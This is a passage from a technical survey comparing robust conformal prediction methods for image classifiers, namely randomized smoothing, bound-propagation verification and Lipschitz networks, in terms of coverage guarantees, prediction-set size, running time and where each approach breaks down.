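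The base score is transformed before averaging so that the sets are useful. The transformation first replaces each score with its rank, as a fraction, among 500 held-out examples. It then applies a steep sigmoid centred at 0.9, which turns 0.89 into 0.02 and 0.91 into 0.98. The smoothed score becomes roughly the share of noisy copies on which the label ranks among the worst tenth. Few transformed scores lie between the two extremes, which tends to leave fewer smoothed scores near the threshold, so raising the threshold admits fewer extra labels. With this transformation, the average CIFAR-10 set had 2.29 labels with 256 samples and 1.82 with 4,096.

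Yan and colleagues construct a case in which the transformation may not help, and Jeary and colleagues found that the prediction sets still contained every label after it for some choices of held-out data. On ImageNet, with one minus the probability as the score, the sets contained all thousand labels even after the transformation. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives a smaller error when the sampled scores vary little, reduced the average set to 59 labels.

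Yan and colleagues also propose training the network for this purpose. They calibrate on one half of each training batch and predict on the other, include the ε/σ correction, and penalize large sets. This made the CIFAR-100 sets smaller but gave no benefit on CIFAR-10.

### Using more than the mean

The mean of the noisy scores discards much of the information in the samples. Suppose a label scores 0.4 on half the noisy copies of an image and 0.6 on the other half. The mean is 0.5, and with ε/σ = 0.5 the mean-based bound allows a clean average as low as Φ(−0.5), or about 0.31. That worst case requires a function that jumps between 0 and 1, but the sampled scores are all 0.4 or 0.6.

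CDF-aware sets (CAS), the 2024 method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, use the whole distribution of scores. In the example, the share of copies that score 0.6 could have been as low as 31% before the attack. The rest would have scored 0.4, so the clean average was at least 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.31, or 0.46. For a real score, CAS divides the range into many levels and bounds the probability that the score exceeds each one. It can also apply the correction at calibration, which requires one bound per calibration image instead of one for every label of every test image.

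CAS still needs many samples because it must estimate a whole distribution for each calibration image. The original experiments used 10,000 samples per image. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that on CIFAR-10, with fewer than about 2,000 samples, the sampling correction makes CAS sets considerably larger. On ImageNet with a 90% target, even 2,000 samples gave sets that contained every label.

Their own method, binarized conformal prediction (BinCP), reduces each noisy copy to a pass or a fail:

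1. Fix a share p in advance, such as 0.6.
2. Choose the smallest score limit τ at which enough calibration images would have their true label accepted. A label is accepted if at least a share p of its noisy scores are at or below τ. "Enough" means ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ of the n images, as in ordinary conformal prediction.
3. Keep τ, but lower the required share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).
4. For a new image, return every label whose share of passes reaches the lower requirement.

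The implicit score is a quantile of the noisy scores instead of their mean, so those scores do not need to be bounded. Step 3 is the only certificate in the procedure. With ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, if at least 60% of the clean image's noisy copies would pass, at least 40% of the attacked image's noisy copies must pass. The calculation depends only on p, ε and σ, so it is the same for all images and labels.

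BinCP must still allow for sampling error, so it computes Clopper–Pearson limits, the same exact binomial limits used in the coverage audit, for every calibration image and every label of the test image. Suppose there are 200 calibration images and ten labels, and the defender accepts a total failure probability of 1%. Ignoring the small change this makes to the calibration level, the required share falls from 40% to about 32% with 2,000 samples and to about 13% with 150. Even a 13% threshold may exclude a clearly wrong label, because such a label may pass on hardly any copies. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that about 150 samples were enough to produce small sets on CIFAR-10.

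### One noisy copy per image

RCP1, the single-sample method that Zargarbashi and colleagues introduced in 2025, bounds the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. It does not bound each label's score or estimate an average. The coverage floor given earlier for RCP1 was for an unchanged target. The same floor also yields robust sets if the defender calibrates on the noisy images with a higher target.

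When the test image is clean, the noisy calibration and test images are exchangeable because the noise has the same distribution for all images, so coverage is at least the chosen level. For fixed calibration data, calibration noise and test image, c is the probability, over the test noise alone, that the set contains the true label. Whether the set contains that label is a yes-or-no function of the noisy test image, so c is a smoothed score. An attack can lower this probability no further than Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − ε/σ).

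This floor applies to one image, and c differs between images, so the last step is to average the floor over images. The floor is a convex function of c, so its average is never below its value at the average c. For example, suppose c is 1 for 80% of images and 0.5 for the rest, so the average is 0.9. With ε/σ = 0.5, the worst attack leaves average coverage of at least 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.31, or 86%. If c were 0.9 for every image, the guarantee would be only 78%. RCP1 assumes that c is the same for every image because the defender does not know how it varies.

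To guarantee 1 − α under attack, the defender calibrates at the level that the worst attack would bring down to 1 − α:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + ε/σ).

For α = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the raised level is Φ(1.28 + 0.5), or about 96.3%. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured 96.6% coverage on clean CIFAR-10 images at these settings. In the paper's pseudocode, the line that computes the threshold uses the original α, although the text correctly uses the raised level. An implementation that copies that line guarantees only 78% coverage.

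The raised level limits the radius when calibration data is scarce:

| Radius ε (α = 0.1, σ = 0.5) | Calibration level | Fewest calibration images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 26 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 88 |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 369 |
| 1.00 | 99.95% | about 1,940 |

The CIFAR-10 experiments with a ResNet used a tenth of 2,048 images, or about 205, for calibration. At ε = 0.75, the threshold would be the score at rank 206 × 0.9973, which rounds up to 206. There are only 205 scores, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains all ten labels. The size of the calibration set therefore decides the result here, although Zargarbashi and colleagues write that it does not ultimately affect performance. With 369 calibration images, the threshold would be finite, but it would be the largest calibration score and the sets would probably still be large. Lip-rcp avoids this problem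 because a larger radius changes the value of its threshold but not the rank.

RCP1 guarantees coverage on average over the calibration data, the test image and all the noise. The earlier methods have a stronger guarantee that, apart from sampling failures, the robust set covers every attacked version of an image if the uncorrected set covers the clean one. Under RCP1, an attack can lower one image's coverage from 97% to 92% and a harder image's from 50% to 31%. Average coverage stays at 90% or above, but a class that was already hard to cover may lose coverage.

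The attacker must also choose the perturbation before the defender draws the test noise. Once the noise is known, the classifier's output is a fixed function of the perturbation, and the attacker can search for one that removes the true label from the prediction set for that noisy image. The bound on c does not rule this out, because it applies to an average over random noise, and the noise is now fixed. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) states that the attacker may know the network's weights and the clean image, and that the defender does not need a permanently secret random seed but must draw fresh noise for every query.

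Because each submission draws fresh noise, the same photograph can receive two different sets if it is submitted twice. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that the sets varied much more than with BinCP at 150 samples. Someone who can resubmit an image can exploit this by keeping the most convenient set. If each draw independently has a 10% chance of missing the true label, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten draws will miss it.

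In return, the defender can use a much larger model. One of the CIFAR-10 pipelines removes the noise with a 50-million-parameter diffusion model and then classifies the image with a vision transformer, whose attention layers would rule out a useful Lipschitz bound. RCP1 also works for regression, because its certificate does not depend on the kind of set the procedure returns.

### Propagating bounds through the layers

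Verifiably robust conformal prediction (VRCP), the method of Jeary and colleagues, bounds the scores without noise, using a verifier's guaranteed limits on the network's outputs. Exact limits are usually impractical to compute because complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues note. VRCP accepts any valid limits, and the experiments used CROWN and α-CROWN, a slower variant that gives tighter limits.

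CROWN encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the input. Linear layers need no approximation. For a ReLU, CROWN uses the range of values that can reach it. If they are all positive or all negative, the ReLU is exactly linear over that range. If they run from −1 to 1, for example, CROWN draws the upper line through (−1, 0) and (1, 1), and a lower line through the origin.

CROWN bounds a neuron in a later layer by substituting these lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has a linear function of the input alone. The maximum and minimum of that function over a perturbation ball of radius ε are its value at the centre plus or minus ε times a norm of its coefficients. The norm is the Euclidean length for ℓ2 attacks and the sum of absolute values for ℓ∞ attacks, so the same procedure handles both.

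Because CROWN works backwards through the network, its bound can account for effects that cancel between layers. In the earlier chain of ten linear layers that alternately stretch and shrink each coordinate, CROWN would compute the true amplification of 1, whereas multiplying the layers' constants gives 1,024.

The bounds are no longer exact after an activation. At an input of 0, the upper line in the example allows an output of 0.5, although the ReLU returns 0. If the range were −2 to 2, the line would allow 1. A wider range therefore gives a looser enclosure, which widens the ranges in the next layer and loosens the enclosures there too. *Certified but Private* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs about neural networks, describes the algorithm's bounds at each layer as dependent on the bounds already computed for all earlier layers, so the looseness accumulates with depth. A larger radius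 also loosens the enclosures, because more neurons then have ranges that cross zero.

The computation also grows with depth. Each layer needs its own backward pass to the input, so ten layers take 55 single-layer steps and fifty take 1,275. A verifier can tighten its bounds by splitting the input region and bounding each part separately, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains for control systems. This is practical when the input has a few dimensions, but halving the range of every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image would create 2^3,072 parts.

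As with the Lipschitz correction, the defender can apply the bounds at test time (VRCP-I) or at calibration (VRCP-C). VRCP-C computes its threshold from the highest possible score of each calibration image's true label. These worst-case scores are exchangeable with the test image's worst-case score, which is at least as high as the score the attacker achieves. The prediction set for the attacked image therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

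VRCP-C needs no verification after calibration, so each prediction takes one ordinary forward pass. But its radius is fixed, whereas VRCP-I can use a different radius for each test image. VRCP-I also gave slightly smaller sets in the image tests.

Jeary and colleagues tested ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.001 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary sets covered 87.2% of the attacked images, VRCP-C 93.1% and VRCP-I 94.7%. An ℓ2 guarantee also covers ℓ∞ attacks if its radius is large enough, although Jeary and colleagues describe smoothing as limited to ℓ2 attacks. A change of 0.001 to each of an image's 3,072 values has an ℓ2 length of 0.055, well within the radii that smoothing handles. The required radius grows with image size and reaches 0.39 at the usual ImageNet resolution of 224 × 224.

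For regression, the network predicts a lower and an upper quantile of the unknown number, and conformal prediction widens the interval between them by the calibration threshold at each end. If the quantiles are 2.0 and 5.0 and the threshold is 0.3, the ordinary interval runs from 1.7 to 5.3. If the verifier finds that the lower quantile could have been as low as 1.8 and the upper one as high as 5.4, VRCP-I returns the interval from 1.5 to 5.7. With a Lipschitz network, the defender could instead widen the ordinary interval by L·ε at each end.

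Jeary and colleagues tested VRCP on three simulated tasks in which a network predicts the total reward of moving agents. Under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.04, coverage fell as low as 74.5% for the ordinary intervals but stayed above 92% on every task for both versions of VRCP. The attacks used a single gradient step, so stronger ones might lower the ordinary intervals' coverage further. For large networks, Jeary and colleagues expect complete verification to take too long and incomplete verification to give bounds too loose to use.

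### Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees

All these methods guarantee coverage as a probability over the data, but they differ in whether the bound itself can fail. A Lipschitz or CROWN bound holds for every image, apart from rounding errors. A bound from Monte Carlo samples can fail when the samples are unrepresentative, so RSCP+, CAS and BinCP deduct that risk from the permitted error rate. In the RSCP+ experiments, the deduction was 0.2 percentage points from a permitted error rate of 10%. The prediction sets are larger mostly because of the width of the error limits.

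For ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all pixel changes, Levine and Feizi designed a form of uniform noise that lets the defender compute the smoothed probabilities exactly, without sampling. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski combined this noise with BinCP, which then needs no sampling correction.

RCP1 needs none either, but it gives up the guarantee for individual images. In their 2026 paper, Zargarbashi and colleagues give up the same guarantee when certifying single predictions. An ordinary certificate is issued only if no permitted attack could have changed the prediction. Their proxy certificate is issued if one noisy copy of the input passes a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a cut-off. They calibrate the test so that, on average, an attack changes the prediction and the result is still certified for at most a share α of inputs.

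On ImageNet with ε = 0.14 and α = 5%, the proxy approved 56.1% of images using one forward pass per image, while full smoothing approved 70.1% using 1,950 passes per image. Both methods needed another 50 passes to choose the label. The proxy's measured error rate was 2.29%, but the guarantee does not apply to any particular image or class.

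## Set size and running time compared

Lip-rcp is among the fastest ways to compute robust prediction sets. It is less clear whether its sets are also among the smallest, because two research groups published comparisons in 2025 with opposite results. The groups used different networks and methods, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

### The cost of one score

Nearly all the computing time goes into running or analysing the network, so Massena and colleagues compare methods by the cost of computing a single non-conformity score, where N is the number of Monte Carlo samples. The rows for BinCP and RCP1 follow the running-time analysis of Zargarbashi and colleagues.

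| Method | One calibration score | One test score |
|---|---|---|
| RSCP | N passes | N passes |
| CAS | N passes | N passes, plus a bound for the label |
| BinCP | N passes | N passes |
| VRCP-I | 1 pass | 1 verifier run |
| VRCP-C | 1 verifier run | 1 pass |
| RCP1 | 1 pass | 1 pass |
| lip-rcp | 1 pass | 1 pass |

One forward pass produces the logits of all labels, so scoring a thousand labels takes no more passes than scoring ten. The bounds in CAS are an exception, unless the defender applies them only at calibration.

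Smoothing also takes a lot of memory, because running all N copies of an image together requires N times the memory of one copy. Smaller batches need less memory but take longer. According to Massena and colleagues, the computation needed for verification grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers, so a verifier that works well on a small network may be unusable on a large one.

The same group found almost no difference in running time between lip-rcp and ordinary conformal prediction on CIFAR-10, using 4,750 images for calibration and 4,750 for testing. A single pass through a large network can still be slow. On ImageNet, the larger RCP1 pipeline combines a denoiser of 552 million parameters with a transformer of 305 million. Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate that it takes 33 seconds to process 1,000 images on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. BinCP with 128 samples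 would take 71 minutes on the same pipeline.

### The lip-rcp experiments

Massena and colleagues compared lip-rcp with smoothing and verification on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with a 90% coverage target. They averaged the results over 25 random splits, using the same numbers of calibration, holdout and test images as Jeary and colleagues. Lip-rcp gave the smallest sets on all three datasets, with coverage close to the target.

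The methods ran on different networks: Lip-rcp on a 1-Lipschitz network, CAS on a ResNet50, and VRCP on a small network designed for verification on CIFAR-10. Some of the VRCP results came from the original paper instead of a new run. Massena and colleagues credit their result to robust training, tight bounds and the absence of sampling corrections. Robust training is a property of the network, while the other two are properties of the certificate. Because the comparison changes both the network and the certificate, it cannot show how much each contributed.

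In a smaller experiment, all methods used the same 1-Lipschitz network, a plain convolutional design with 10.7 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Method, same 1-Lipschitz network | Labels per set | Coverage | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| lip-rcp | 1.889 | 92.83% | 10 s |
| CAS, 1,024 samples | 2.302 | 94.60% | 2,615 s |
| VRCP with CROWN | none | none | ran out of memory |

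The lip-rcp sets were 18% smaller than the CAS sets and took less than 1/250 of the time to compute. The average number of wrong labels in a set equals the average set size minus the coverage. This gives 0.96 wrong labels per image for lip-rcp, 29% fewer than the 1.36 for CAS.

On ImageNet at ε = 0.02, lip-rcp returned 111.0 labels on average and took 0.012 seconds per image. CAS, with 1,024 samples and a ResNet50, returned all 1,000 labels for every image and took 7.92 seconds per image. Massena and colleagues could not run VRCP on a network of this size.

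### Were the baselines fair?

CAS ran on only 500 ImageNet images because it requires so much computation, while lip-rcp ran on 50,000. The difference in sample size did not matter. When Massena and colleagues repeated the lip-rcp test with 500 images, the sets averaged 118.5 labels and had 97.5% coverage, compared with 97.4% in the full test.

The number of samples matters much more. CAS returned every ImageNet label even with 2,000 samples when Zargarbashi and Bojchevski tested it at a 90% target, so the same result with 1,024 samples was predictable. CAS has to bound the scores of all the calibration images and candidate labels at once, which in the 1,024-sample test meant 200 images and 1,000 labels. If the total failure probability is 1%, Hoeffding's inequality allows each estimated share to be off by about 0.076. A network with 1,000 classes may well give the true label of a hard image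 less probability than that. The certified lower bound is then zero, and every label meets it.

The result therefore shows a weakness of CAS at this sample size, but it is little evidence about smoothing in general. BinCP would have been a stronger baseline. Massena and colleagues mention it as independent work but did not test it.

They also set the noise level to σ = 2ε without tuning it, and acknowledge that tuning could improve the CAS results. The correction for Gaussian noise depends on ε/σ, and this rule fixes that ratio at 0.5 however weak the attack is. The rule is reasonable at ε = 0.125, where it gives σ = 0.25. At ε = 0.02, it gives σ = 0.04, so the correction is no smaller even though the radius is. Under the RCP1 formula, for example, a 90% guarantee at ε = 0.02 requires calibrating at 96.3% with σ = 0.04, but only at 91.3% with σ = 0.25.

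Stronger noise usually requires training the network with noise too, but the ResNet50 used for CAS on ImageNet was trained normally. On CIFAR-10, Massena and colleagues tested a noise-trained ResNet110 with 64 samples, and every set contained all ten labels. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that all recent multi-sample methods return uninformative sets with so few samples, so this test does not show whether noise training would have helped.

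The noise level may also affect how verification compares with smoothing. Jeary and colleagues used σ = 2ε at ε = 0.02 and found that VRCP gave smaller sets than RSCP+. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, whose main experiments used σ = 0.12 or more, report BinCP sets half the size of VRCP's at the same radius. The networks and smoothing methods also differed, so noise is only part of the explanation.

The running times depend heavily on hardware and software. Zargarbashi and colleagues ran 1,000 noisy copies of each of 50,000 ImageNet images through a ResNet in 2 hours and 52 minutes, or 0.21 seconds per image, on an H100. The CAS test took nearly 40 times as long per image with about the same number of passes, on two RTX 4090s, which are consumer graphics cards. The hardware probably explains only part of the gap, since computing a CAS bound for each of 1,000 labels also takes time.

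A better smoothing implementation could reduce lip-rcp's 660-fold speed advantage on ImageNet but not remove it, because smoothing's thousand passes through a network take far more computation than lip-rcp's single pass through a network of similar size.

### The reply from RCP1

Like lip-rcp, RCP1 runs the network once per image. Zargarbashi and colleagues compared RCP1 with lip-rcp and VRCP on CIFAR-10, using the small radii common to those two methods and coverage targets of 90% and 95%. RCP1 produced smaller sets than both. For lip-rcp and VRCP, they used the results reported in the papers on those methods.

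RCP1 had a much better classifier in this test. It used the denoiser and vision transformer described earlier, and the transformer is 97.9% accurate on clean images. At that accuracy, predicting only the top label exceeds a 90% coverage target, so sets can average one label or fewer. The 1-Lipschitz network, with 72.6% accuracy, gave sets averaging 2.07 labels even without any correction.

With a ResNet instead of the transformer, RCP1 loses this advantage. At radius 0.06, its CIFAR-10 sets averaged 2.16 labels with σ = 0.25 and 2.68 with σ = 0.5. Lip-rcp's sets at radius 0.03 averaged 1.89 labels on the shared network and 1.72 on the larger network from the earlier comparison of score functions. Halving RCP1's radius to 0.03 would lower its calibration level from 93.6% to 92.0% at σ = 0.25. Extrapolation from its results at larger radii suggests that its sets would then average roughly 1.9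 labels, about the same as lip-rcp's on the shared network.

Among smoothing methods, BinCP gives smaller sets than RCP1 when there is enough compute for extra passes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25 and σ = 0.25, BinCP's sets averaged about 2.9 labels with 200 samples, compared with 4.2 for RCP1.

The ImageNet results are much stronger, even with a ResNet. Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrated on a tenth of the 50,000 images and repeated the experiment 100 times.

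| Radius (RCP1, ImageNet, ResNet) | Labels per set | Coverage | Sets with at most 1 label | Sets with at most 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 14.0 | 92.1% | 13.9% | 62.6% |
| 0.25 | 34.0 | 96.4% | 8.2% | 43.2% |
| 0.37 | 57.8 | 97.9% | 5.8% | 33.7% |
| 0.50 | 98.5 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.75 | 275.2 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

At three times the radius, the RCP1 sets are about one eighth the size of lip-rcp's. They are still smaller at radius 0.50, which is 25 times lip-rcp's radius of 0.02. But RCP1 lacks lip-rcp's guarantee for individual images.

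These comparisons assume that both groups measured the radius on the same scale, but neither paper states its range of pixel values. If only one group measured attacks after input normalization, the two papers' radii could easily differ by a factor of four. Resizing also affects the scale, since enlarging a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 multiplies the ℓ2 norm of a smooth perturbation by about seven.

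An ordinary mismatch in pixel scale could not reverse the ImageNet result. Even if RCP1's radius of 0.50 corresponded to only 0.125 on lip-rcp's scale, it would still be more than six times lip-rcp's radius, and RCP1's sets would still be smaller. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet results are so close that a fourfold mismatch could change which method looks better.

### Network or certificate?

Coverage on clean images helps separate the certificate's effect on set size from the network's. Lip-rcp raises the threshold by a fixed amount, so its sets are the same as ordinary conformal sets with a higher coverage target. RCP1 also uses a higher target, but on noisy images. Set size depends on how far the certificate requires the target to rise and how many labels the network takes to reach it.

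On ImageNet, lip-rcp's correction raised coverage to 97.4%, with a set size of 111 labels. In the RCP1 table, that coverage falls between the rows for radii 0.25 and 0.37, where the set size is roughly 50 labels. So at the same coverage, RCP1's noise-trained ResNet returns fewer than half as many labels as lip-rcp's 1-Lipschitz network.

The certificate affects set size more than the network does. At ε = 0.02 and σ = 0.5, RCP1 would only have to raise its target coverage to 90.7%. Its sets would average fewer than 14 labels, because they average 14 at the larger radius of 0.06. So the better network reduces set size by slightly more than a factor of two, and the smaller rise in coverage reduces it by at least another factor of three.

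This separation is approximate. Lip-rcp's rise in coverage depends on both the network's margins and the certificate, and RCP1's smaller rise is possible partly because its guarantee holds only on average.

On CIFAR-10, the two certificates are much closer. At ε = 0.03, RCP1 would calibrate at 92.0% with σ = 0.25, while lip-rcp's coverage was 92.8% on one network and 94.9% on the other. The transformer's higher accuracy is the more likely reason for RCP1's smaller sets on this dataset.

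In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) tested the two kinds of certificate more carefully on one network. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They measured certified pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that provably keep their correct class under attack, rather than set size. Their smoothing baseline, SegCertify, can decline to classify a pixel, and they counted such pixels as errors.

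The first experiment used pet photographs of 128 × 128 pixels and an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. Both certificates ran on the same Lipschitz network, and smoothing used the best of seven noise levels for each number of samples. Even so, smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to beat the Lipschitz certificate, at about 2,000 times the running time. This is better evidence for the Lipschitz bound than the CIFAR-10 test on a shared network, which used untuned noise.

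The second experiment used street scenes of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels from the Cityscapes dataset. This time, smoothing ran on an unconstrained network trained with noise.

| Cityscapes, by ℓ2 radius | Passes per image | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.10, smoothing | 60 | 53.5% | 60 s |
| 0.10, smoothing | 80 | 83.1% | 62 s |
| 0.17, Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
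| 0.17, smoothing | 60 | 38.9% | 60 s |
| 0.17, smoothing | 120 | 84.8% | 63 s |

When smoothing used its own network, it overtook the Lipschitz certificate at radius 0.10 with only 80 passes. The two experiments used different images and numbers of classes, so their sample counts are not strictly comparable. But such a large difference suggests that smoothing did better on Cityscapes mainly because it could use a better network.

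In the same study, the constraint reduced accuracy. With the same architecture and training aimed at accuracy, the unconstrained network classified 94.4% of Cityscapes pixels correctly and the Lipschitz network 92.1%. The gap was much wider in mean intersection over union, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions and weights every class equally. The unconstrained network scored 64.6 and the Lipschitz network 51.8. The constraint therefore appears to hurt most on classes that occupy few pixels.

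The Cityscapes running times are another reason not to use seconds as a substitute for the number of passes. Doubling the passes from 60 to 120 added only about three seconds. Most of the minute per image probably went into statistical tests on a million pixels.

The segmentation results support using the Lipschitz bound over methods that estimate an average from many samples, but they do not apply to RCP1, which has no sampling error to correct. A direct test would run RCP1 and lip-rcp on the same 1-Lipschitz network, with RCP1's noise level tuned on separate data. Also running RCP1 on an unconstrained network would show how much the choice of network affects the results.

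Better Lipschitz networks could also change the ranking. LipNeXt, the 2026 design described earlier, has 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so its top prediction alone would meet a 90% target on clean images. Lip-rcp sets built on it might average close to one label at small radii. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt model has 57.0% accuracy, so its sets would need many more labels to reach the same target.

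### What to report besides the average

Average set size can hide how much a method's sets vary in size. Zargarbashi and colleagues give the example of a method that returns a single label for half of all ImageNet images and all 1,000 labels for the rest, for an average of about 500. Another method that always returns 100 labels has a much smaller average, but its sets are never precise enough to act on.

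Lip-rcp's average of 111 labels could likewise arise in several ways. Every set might contain about 111 labels, which would make nearly all of them too long to use. Alternatively, nine sets in ten might contain 12 labels while the tenth contains all 1,000, so a person could review most of the sets and send the rest to a specialist.

In the RCP1 results on ImageNet, most of the growth in average set size between radius 0.06 and radius 0.25 comes from images whose sets were already large or became so. At radius 0.06, 63% of the sets have at most ten labels, and the other 37% must average about 30 for the overall average to be 14.0. At radius 0.25, 43% have at most ten labels, and the rest average about 56.

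The share of small sets can also be misleading, because a method can produce small sets by leaving out the true label. The conformal guarantee does not prevent this, because it holds only on average. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore also measured coverage among the small sets, and found it above the target in every configuration they tested. Empty sets need to be counted separately, because they lower the average set size and increase the share of small sets but give the user no label.

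When comparing certificates, the most useful additional number is the average size of the ordinary sets from the same network. If those sets average 2.0 labels and the robust sets 2.2, the certificate adds only 0.2 labels, and a more accurate classifier would help more than a tighter bound. A comparison should also report coverage on clean images alongside both sizes, and give the radius with its norm, the image resolution and the range of pixel values.

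Running times are easier to interpret alongside the number of passes through the network, the hardware and the batch size. Timing calibration separately also helps, because a defender calibrates once but may then classify millions of images.

Average set size also varies with the calibration set. With about 205 calibration images, the average size of RCP1's CIFAR-10 sets at radius 0.06 and σ = 0.25 had a standard deviation of 0.24 labels between runs. Massena and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.04 for ordinary sets from a 1-Lipschitz network with 4,750 calibration images. The difference between lip-rcp and CAS on the shared network was 0.41 labels, so a single run with only 205 calibration images could easily exaggerate a gap of that size or hide most of it.

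## Where the approach stops working

The comparisons so far involved small ℓ2 perturbations, image classification, and networks that the researchers could train for the purpose. When one of these conditions changes, lip-rcp gives much larger sets or no guarantee.

### Larger radii

Lip-rcp lowers the logit threshold by the full L·ε for every image, even where the logits are nearly flat. When L·ε is small and most wrong labels' logits are far below the threshold, this adds few labels. Once L·ε is as large as the typical gap between the threshold and those logits, the sets contain too many wrong labels to be useful.

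Take a classifier with 1,000 labels, L = 1 and a threshold of t = 0.50. Suppose the logits of the 999 wrong labels for one image roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2.

| Radius ε | Corrected threshold | Wrong labels in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.48 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 23 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 106 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 500 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 893 |
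| 1.00 | −0.50 | 993 |

Now suppose that, near this image, no logit changes by more than 0.4 times the distance moved. At radius 0.25, a correction of 0.10 would be enough, and the set would contain 23 wrong labels instead of 106. A verifier such as CROWN can compute such a local bound if the network is small enough. The larger of two valid lower bounds on a score is also valid, so the defender can run the verifier only on images whose sets are too large.

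Rescaling the logits does not extend the usable radius, because it rescales the Lipschitz constant L by the same factor, as Chiron and colleagues point out. Only training for wider margins at the same L extends the radius, and that can lower accuracy.

Massena and colleagues tested robust sets at radii of 0.02 and 0.03 and left larger ones to future work. They followed the benchmark of Jeary and colleagues, which uses small radii suited to formal verification. A radius of 0.03 is a small fraction of their networks' training margins, but 0.25 is 42% of the margin on CIFAR-10 and 83% on TinyImageNet. They did use ε = 0.25 in the poisoning experiment, where the limit on the number of altered images kept the threshold from moving far.

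There is good reason to test smoothing at radii of 0.25 and above, as smoothing papers do. With σ = 0.5, an attack of length 0.03 can lower a smoothed score of 0.70 only to about 0.68. That drop of 0.02 is well below the error limit for 256 samples, which was 0.116, so a test at that radius would mostly measure sampling error. An attack of length 0.25 can lower the same score to 0.51, a drop of 0.19.

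Lipschitz networks can certify single predictions at much larger radii than those in the lip-rcp tests. Hu and colleagues report results on ImageNet at radii of 0.14 and 1, which are 7 and 50 times lip-rcp's. However, prediction sets could still be large at these radii. Certified accuracy counts only the images that the network classifies correctly by a wide margin, which were 41.2% of the total at radius 0.14. To reach 90% coverage, the sets must also contain the true labels of most of the harder images, and those images determine the threshold.

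### Other norms

Massena and colleagues write that their guarantee does not generalize to ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks, but inequalities between norms extend it in a limited way. A change's ℓ2 length never exceeds its ℓ1 length, so the ℓ2 guarantee also covers ℓ1 attacks of the same radius. But an ℓ∞ attacker can change all d numbers in an image by the full radius, which makes the change's ℓ2 length √d times that radius.

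| Colour image | d | √d | ℓ2 radius needed for 1/255 | ℓ2 radius needed for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.22 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388.0 | 1.52 | 12.17 |

A change of 1/255 in a pixel value is one step on an ordinary 256-level display. Covering a change of one step in every pixel value would require about 7 times the radius that Massena and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and 76 times the radius they tested on ImageNet. The ImageNet radius would be 1.52, and a correction of that size would admit every label in the example above.

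The same conversion shows that the tested radii allow only small changes. Suppose an image is stored with 256 levels and pixel values run from 0 to 1. At radius 0.02, an attacker can change at most 26 of the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet image, by one step each. At radius 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the limit is 58 of 3,072 numbers.

The factor √d is a worst case, when a logit responds equally strongly to every number in the image. If it responded to only 100 of them, the factor would be 10. Luo and colleagues define a Lipschitz constant for any pair of input and output norms. The defender needs the one that relates ℓ∞ changes in the input to changes in a single logit, and cannot get it directly from the layers' spectral norms.

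Another option is to build a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm from the start. In a linear layer, this requires the absolute values of the weights in each row to sum to at most 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows why networks that combine such layers with elementwise activations perform badly.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must detect whether all d pixels of a black-and-white image are white. Turning one pixel black changes the class and moves the image a distance of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, so a certified radius of 1/2 is possible in principle. But a neuron whose weights add up to 1 can give each pixel a weight of only 1/d on average, so turning one pixel black may change its output no more than darkening every pixel by 1/d would. They prove that for this task and similar ones, there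 are datasets on which no network of this type can certify a radius above 1/(2d). For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1/24 of an 8-bit brightness step.

Taking the minimum over all pixels solves the problem. The minimum drops from 1 to 0 when any pixel turns black, yet it never changes by more than ε if no pixel does. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) introduced networks based on a similar operation. Each neuron computes

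‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between its input x and a stored vector w, plus a constant b. A network of such neurons is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm at any size. Lip-rcp could use it directly, with a logit correction of 8/255, or 0.031, instead of the 1.74 that an ℓ2 network needs on CIFAR-10.

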